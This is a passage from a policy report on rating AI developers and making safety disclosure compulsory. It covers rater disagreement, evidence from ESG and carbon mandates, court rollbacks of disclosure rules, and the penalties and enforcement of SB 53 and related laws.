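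For safeguards, Rater 1 accepts the published failure rates of 2% for Developer A and 5% for Developer B. Rater 2 raises A's rate to about 18%, as in the earlier example, because A made one attempt per prompt and B made ten. The raters agree about incident reporting.

| | Weight | Rater 1: A | Rater 1: B | Rater 2: A | Rater 2: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 40% | 100 | 67 | 60 | 100 |
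| Safeguards | 40% | 98 | 95 | 82 | 95 |
| Incident reporting | 20% | 80 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| **Total** | | **95** | **77** | **73** | **90** |

Rater 1 scores Developer A well above Developer B, and Rater 2 does the reverse. Changing the weights would not change which developer Rater 1 ranks first, because A leads on all three items Rater 1 scores. A customer who saw only the totals could not tell which rater to believe, but one who saw the items could work out that Rater 1 had rewarded A for publishing more results without accounting for how many A had withheld.

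### What scores have achieved

The strongest evidence for keeping scores despite these problems comes from *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (2024). Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues report that the 14 companies each disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. This edition used the same 100 indicators as the first, and all eight developers in both editions improved, by an average of 19 points. AI21 Labs gained 50 points, though OpenAI gained only one.

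Some of the new information was minor, such as confirmation that a company did not pay people to create training data, but other disclosures were more useful. An earlier study had found that, of 16 companies that promised the White House they would protect their models from theft, 11 had published nothing about how they did it. In 2025, eight of the 13 companies in the index described their security measures, some for the first time in response to the index's questions. This shows that scoring can prompt companies to disclose information, but not that it made them more careful.

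The AI Safety Index has had a similar effect. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) credits the five companies that took part in the index's winter 2025 survey with giving the public important new information. Cumming wrote it for the institute that runs the survey, but the institute publishes the answers in full, so anyone can judge their importance.

Voluntary cooperation can also fade. The share of companies that agreed to write a report for the transparency index fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company that declined said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for businesses that sell to other businesses, although the three highest-ranked companies all do.

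Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023), in *The Signal in the Noise*, defend ESG ratings even though raters often disagree. They estimate that noise makes up more than 60% of a typical score, but find that the scores also have a common component, which predicts share returns better than any single rating does. That component could reflect a shared bias rather than the truth, and the asset managers that helped pay for the research have an interest in the result. The paper's advice is still sensible. Regulators should standardise what companies disclose and leave raters free to interpret it, because a single official rating would entrench today's mistakes and give companies one target to manipulate.

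### Rules for a sound score

A rater should publish the data for every item, as SaferAI does, and the rule for each mark. This helps both the rater and its readers. The 2025 transparency paper gives Anthropic's total as 43 in one place and 46 in another, and Meta's as 28 and 31. Readers can add up the companies' scores to confirm that only the higher figures fit the published average.

Raters should score disclosure and performance separately. Suppose the law lists ten tests and Developer A's model fails three of them. If Developer A reports all ten results, it gets 100% for disclosure and 70% for performance. If it hides the three failures, it gets 70% for disclosure and 100% for performance on the tests it reported. Both average 85%, so a combined score gives Developer A no incentive to report the failures. With separate scores, readers can see from the 70% for disclosure that three results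 are missing.

Averaging also lets a company offset a serious failing with several minor strengths. Berg and colleagues point out that under a typical ESG formula, a company could treat women worse and gay employees better and keep the same score. An AI developer could similarly make up for not testing its models for biological weapons risks by watermarking the images they generate. A rater can prevent this by capping the overall grade of any company that fails to report on one of the most serious dangers.

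Indicators need a fixed core for the same reason that tests do. Had the transparency index also scored a few companies on both the old and the new indicators in 2025, readers would know how much of the six-point fall came from stricter indicators. A rater should always publish the average for companies that appear in both years, too.

Finally, a score should come with a measure of its uncertainty. In 2025 the two researchers scoring the transparency index initially disagreed on 138 of 1,300 marks, or about 11 per company, and companies' objections and clarifications then raised the average score by almost ten points. Google's 41 and Amazon's 39 are therefore effectively tied, as are Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in the AI Safety Index, which are a hundredth of a point apart. Letter grades can make small gaps look important, since xAI's F is closer in score to Alibaba's D− than Google DeepMind's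 C is to OpenAI's. Sorting companies into three or four broad groups, as Wan and colleagues do alongside their ranking, would be about as precise as the evidence allows.

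## Making disclosure compulsory and keeping the rule in force

Developers can refuse to cooperate with a rating organisation, and most of those the transparency index approached in 2025 refused to write a report for it. A law is harder to ignore if someone enforces it and it survives the challenges that usually follow. Some sustainability reporting mandates changed companies' behaviour, others produced mostly standard phrases, and courts or legislators later blocked or cut back several.

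### Voluntary, comply-or-explain and compulsory rules

Under a voluntary standard, a company decides whether to report. Under a comply-or-explain rule, it must either follow the standard or publish its reasons for departing from it. Under a compulsory rule, it must comply on every listed item. If Developer A skipped a listed test of whether its model could help someone make biological weapons, it could stay silent under a voluntary standard, would have to publish a reason under a comply-or-explain rule, and would have broken the law under a compulsory one.

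Comply-or-explain suits a field in which companies differ widely, because it lets them adapt their reports and probably costs them less. But companies can give perfunctory explanations, as Christensen and colleagues point out in their review of the research. The approach therefore depends on investors or customers punishing companies that do this, and few readers of AI disclosures can.

The broadest international comparison supports firmer rules. *The Effects of Mandatory ESG Disclosure Around the World* (Krueger, Sautner and colleagues, 2024) found that ESG mandates made companies' shares easier to trade. The effect was strongest where a government body had imposed the rule, where companies could not opt out by explaining why they hadn't complied, and where there was strong informal pressure to comply. Ease of trading matters to investors, but it doesn't show that a company polluted less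 or treated its workers better.

### What the British carbon rule achieved

The UK's 2013 rule on greenhouse gases provides better evidence on conduct. Grewal's study of it, described earlier, relied on companies' self-reported emissions. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) used verified figures instead. Power stations, steel mills and other large sites in Europe already had to report their emissions to a public register for the EU's carbon market. The researchers traced each site to its ultimate owner over ten years around 2013, and compared sites owned by listed British companies with those owned by listed companies elsewhere in the EU.

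This is a difference-in-differences design. Suppose emissions fell by 12% at the British-owned sites and by 4% at the others (invented figures). The estimated effect of the rule would be a reduction of eight percentage points, assuming emissions at the two groups of sites would otherwise have changed at the same rate.

The actual estimate was also about 8%. Emissions fell by about 10% relative to sales and 13% relative to the cost of goods sold, and gross margins did not change significantly. Companies with many sites, foreign operations or several lines of business tended to make smaller cuts. Emissions fell even though each site's emissions were already public and more than two thirds of the affected companies had been answering CDP's questionnaire. The rule added a total for the whole company to its annual report.

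Other estimates are higher. Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, put the cut at about 16%, using answers to CDP's questionnaire and commercial estimates. A 2020 version of Downar and colleagues' paper reported a cut of 14% to 18% and a 9% rise in production costs, which higher sales almost offset. The published 8% is the safest figure to rely on, but it has weaknesses too. The same British law introduced other environmental reporting duties, and the researchers had no data on sites outside Europe, where companies could have moved some of their emissions. Britain also began charging power stations a minimum carbon price in 2013, and any study of the period has to separate its effect from that of disclosure.

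### What the EU directive and other mandates achieved

The EU's 2014 directive covered far more topics. Fiechter, Hitz and Lehmann (2022), in *Real Effects of a Widespread CSR Reporting Mandate*, found that companies subject to it increased their social and environmental activities, and started before it took effect. The companies were probably preparing for outsiders to compare them, since there were no new reports yet for readers to react to. AI developers might do the same, so a law that gives a year's notice could have some effect during that year.

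The finding is less solid than the one on British emissions. Scores for social and environmental activity, unlike carbon dioxide measured at a power station, usually draw on what companies publish, and a reporting rule makes them publish more. A company that had always trained its staff in safety could therefore seem to have started only when it first reported the training.

Mandates can also cost companies money. Downar and colleagues cite a study of a Chinese reporting mandate that reduced waste water and sulphur dioxide in the cities where the affected companies were based, but lowered the companies' profitability. That may be a reasonable trade-off for the people who live there. Christensen and colleagues cite research showing that after China, Denmark, Malaysia and South Africa made reporting compulsory, more companies voluntarily hired someone to check their reports.

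Together with the mine-safety study, this evidence suggests that a mandate can change conduct when it requires companies to disclose a measurable fact about the whole company. The power-plant study shows how much of the benefit can be lost when the rule covers only some of a company's operations.

### Companies that answered without saying anything

Two other mandates show what happens when companies can comply without finding out much, or when nobody punishes them for not complying.

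The Dodd-Frank Act required companies registered with the SEC to investigate whether their products contained tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold that had financed armed groups in or near the Democratic Republic of Congo. More than 1,300 companies had to report. Research cited by Christensen and colleagues found that 80% could not determine whether their products contained conflict minerals, and only 1% could say with certainty that their products contained none.

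Not all of this was evasion, since a phone maker may be half a dozen suppliers away from the mine, and smelters mix ore from different places. The SEC also allowed companies to answer "undeterminable" for the first two years. But a reader who wanted to avoid conflict minerals learned almost nothing about most companies, even though those companies had obeyed the law.

Britain's Modern Slavery Act of 2015 required less. A company with a turnover of at least £36 million must publish an annual statement on what it has done to keep forced labour out of its business and supply chains, but it may state that it has done nothing. The act set no fine for failing to publish. In 2019, an independent review for the British government estimated that about 40% of the companies covered were not complying at all. A campaign group cited by Christensen and colleagues found widespread use of stock phrases in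 the published statements.

Christensen and colleagues explain that a company that gains little from informing its readers will try to meet the letter of a rule at the lowest cost. Research on financial reports shows that companies often respond to new requirements by adding more standard text. Detailed rules leave less room for this, but they fit fewer companies, since a rule that suits both a bank and a gold mine usually has to be fairly general.

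Enforcement is also harder than in financial reporting. An accountant can trace a sale through a company's ledger, but social and environmental figures come from many separate systems, some of them at suppliers. Financial regulators rarely employ chemists or engineers. Many companies failed to disclose environmental penalties that SEC rules required them to report, even though the rules set a clear threshold. Christensen and colleagues add that regulators probably treat false statements more seriously than omissions, which gives cautious companies another reason to write vague disclosures.

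These problems are another reason for an AI law to require facts rather than descriptions. If Developer A had to report how many times it had tested whether its model could evade monitoring, and how often the model had succeeded, an official could tell that the report was incomplete just by noticing that a number was missing.

### How courts and legislators cut the rules back

Several of the best-known sustainability mandates have lost some or all of their force:

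| Rule | What happened | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| US conflict-minerals rule | An appeals court struck down a required statement in 2014 and confirmed its decision in 2015. Companies still have to file reports | Compelled speech |
| US federal climate rule | The SEC adopted it in March 2024, suspended it a month later and stopped defending it in March 2025. No company has had to report under it | Lack of authority, cost, compelled speech |
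| California climate laws | An appeals court blocked the law on climate risks (SB 261) in November 2025, pending an appeal, but not the law on emissions (SB 253). The state set August 2026 for the first emissions reports | Compelled speech, conflict with federal law |
| EU's CSRD | Legislators raised the size thresholds in February 2026, which removed most of the roughly 50,000 companies originally covered | Cost, competitiveness |

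The conflict-minerals case matters most for how a rule is worded. Some companies had to state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The court held that requiring this phrase violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to accept moral responsibility for a war. It left in place the duty to investigate and file a report. In 2017, however, SEC staff announced that they would not recommend enforcement action against companies that omitted the most demanding part of the report, which gave companies much less reason to obey the rule even though it remained law.

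The federal climate rule had a different weakness. The SEC had written it under general powers to protect investors, and opponents argued that Congress had never authorised the agency to regulate climate disclosure. The SEC tried to reduce the opposition by dropping scope 3 emissions from the final version, but it was sued anyway. After the change of administration, its acting chairman called the rule costly and intrusive. In September 2025 the appeals court put the case on hold and left the SEC to reconsider the rule or defend it. An agency can abandon its own rule more easily than a legislature can repeal a law.

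A court blocked California's climate law SB 261 but not SB 253, and did not explain why it treated them differently. One plausible explanation is that SB 261 involves more opinion. It requires a company to discuss how climate change threatens its business, while SB 253 requires a company to report the quantity of its emissions. American courts are generally more tolerant of requirements to publish uncontroversial facts.

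The same court had ruled in 2024 that another California law probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and misinformation. A law that made Developer A declare its model "catastrophically dangerous" would be open to similar objections, but one that made it publish the number of tests its model failed would be easier to defend. Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments fall in between, because they combine test results with a judgement about danger.

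European legislators scaled back the CSRD in response to complaints that it cost too much and put European companies at a disadvantage. Free speech had little to do with it. The Commission then cut the number of data points in the ESRS. Britain's carbon rule, by contrast, has lasted. It required companies to disclose scope 1 and 2 emissions and one ratio in a report they already published, and in 2019 the government extended similar duties to large private companies. This is a good reason to start with a few important facts, though one example can't prove that modest rules survive.

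### What a developer can lose

Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Penalties apply to failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making false or misleading statements and, for a large developer, not following its own safety framework. The public cannot sue for breaches of these duties, according to National Law Review, although the California Legislature's *SB 53* lets whistleblowers who win a case over their treatment recover their lawyers' fees.

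SB 53's penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a well-funded start-up with no revenue faces no fine under the law if it ignores its few duties.

The table compares the maximum penalties with the revenue of a company exactly at the $500 million threshold and with Developer A's $2 billion:

| Law | Enforcer | Maximum fine | Share of $500 million | Share of $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
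| SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 0.2% or 0.6% | 0.05% or 0.15% |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | At least 3% | 3% |

A company at the threshold earns $1 million in about 17.5 hours, while Developer A earns that amount in less than 4.5 hours.

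Such a fine deters a company only if the company expects to lose more from it than it gains by breaking the rule. Suppose Developer A expects to lose 1% of its revenue, or $20 million, if customers learn about the five failed tests from the earlier example. Even if it were certain to pay a $1 million fine for a misleading system card, hiding the failures would leave it $19 million better off. If a court treated each of the eight unpublished results as a separate violation, the fine could reach $8 million, still less than the gain. The EU's maximum fine would be $60 million, which would outweigh the gain if the chance of paying it were more than one in three.

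Besides a fine, Developer A could face lawsuits from investors if it had misled them about something material, because it has filed securities documents. A customer might also cancel a contract. These consequences may matter more than the fine, but they mostly protect people who do business with the company, and someone harmed by a stolen model has no such contract.

New York's legislature originally passed much larger fines, of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. *The new frontier*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, lists penalties among the main differences between New York's and California's approaches before New York amended its law to match California's. A fine based on revenue, like the EU's, would be a better model because it doesn't become trivial as a developer grows.

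The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. It can also demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model and, if necessary, restrict the model's sale. It can fine even companies that have not signed the voluntary Code of Practice, because the fines enforce the AI Act.

### Enforcing a company's own promises

SB 53 makes a developer's framework close to legally binding. If a developer promises to test for biological weapons every three months and waits five months, it has broken its framework. If it also announces that it tested on time, it has made a false statement. But if it promised only to test "regularly", the attorney general would probably have no case on either ground.

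A dispute over OpenAI shows that compliance can depend on how a developer words its framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, the nonprofit that logs changes to AI companies' policies, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards its framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. As far as is publicly known, California had not penalised any developer under SB 53 by early December 2026. The New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect.

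California would struggle to find many violations by itself. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, notes that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The state has to rely on news reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's own suspicions. Illinois's audits should help from 2028.

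The level of detail in the frameworks matters as much as the number of investigators. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report by Singer and colleagues on carrying out SB 53, lists the level of detail among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years, along with which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports. If officials accept vague frameworks in the first year, developers will reasonably assume they can keep writing them. The attorney general could instead publish examples of commitments too vague to enforce, which would cost much less than a lawsuit.

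In November 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued several leading developers under California's laws against unfair business practices, rather than SB 53, to stop them from developing more advanced models (Scripps News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks*, 2026). The nonprofits cited company leaders' own warnings about the dangers of AI. Whatever the court decides, other executives may now be more reluctant to give such warnings.

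### Federal attempts to override the states

The federal government could end state disclosure rules before anyone learns how well they work. In July 2025, the Senate removed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December, President Trump issued an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026, according to CSIS, the White House recommended a light federal law that would override state laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and by June states were increasingly regulating AI anyway, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

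The proposals in Congress differ in what they would put in place of the state laws. A bipartisan House draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks but bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, the Great American AI Act would impose disclosure and incident-reporting duties that resemble those of California and New York. It would also let a federal centre set up a system of independent audits, and would authorise $100 million a year for the centre. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and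 let the government block unsafe models.

Whether overriding state laws weakens disclosure therefore depends on what replaces them. A national law with audits and a staffed agency could give readers more information than SB 53 does, while a ban on state laws without a replacement would remove most of the compulsory reporting in the United States. The states have made a good replacement easier to introduce. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three laws let developers meet certain duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards. As of September, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law.

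### The case for leaving disclosure voluntary

Some critics think even these laws go too far. Their best argument is that legal risk makes companies say less. A company can make a voluntary framework ambitious because falling short has few consequences. Once each promise can lead to a fine, lawyers have a reason to replace "every three months" with "regularly". The evidence gives this argument some support. Emissions targets disappeared more often in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure, and the dispute over OpenAI's framework depended on an unclear sentence.

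But companies also say less when they face no legal threat. Participation in the transparency index fell sharply without any legal penalty, and developers were removing numbers from their frameworks before SB 53 took effect. According to Christensen and colleagues, the relationship between disclosure and litigation risk depends on what a company discloses and when. A law can reduce the problem by treating test results and forecasts differently. A developer should be liable if it hides or lies about a test result, but not if it makes an honest forecast about a model's abilities that turns out to be wrong. American securities law already protects many forecasts if the company labels them as forecasts and includes proper warnings.

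A second worry is that rules will freeze practices that are still immature. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks. They defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules. Some of the report's contributors have since moved to Anthropic and OpenAI, and another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, so they know the subject well, but some have a stake in it.

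AEI is a think tank that generally favours free markets, but its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It compares the three state laws and calls compulsory transparency the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The British carbon rule supports this view. It required companies to use "robust and accepted methods" without prescribing one, and emissions still fell. California also has its Department of Technology recommend updates to SB 53 every year, but these take effect only if the legislature acts.

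Finally, opponents argue that compliance costs protect large companies from competition. Adam Thierer warned in testimony to Congress that one or two large states could impose costly rules on the whole country, and the Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI* calls a patchwork of rules "a tax on experimentation". Christensen and colleagues agree that a good system for collecting this kind of information could be expensive, especially for smaller companies. The British study found no significant loss of profit margin, but it covered listed companies with large industrial sites, so it is weak evidence about the effect on a start-up with 12 employees.

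The state AI laws deal with this mainly through their thresholds, which leave small developers with few duties or none. The laws are also more uniform than critics feared, because New York and Illinois copied much of California's. The copying partly confirms Thierer's complaint, but it also lets Developer A use most of the same report in all three states.

The cost of compliance is a better argument against badly targeted duties than against compulsory disclosure itself. Developer A, for example, could fairly complain if three states required it to count its failed tests in three different ways.
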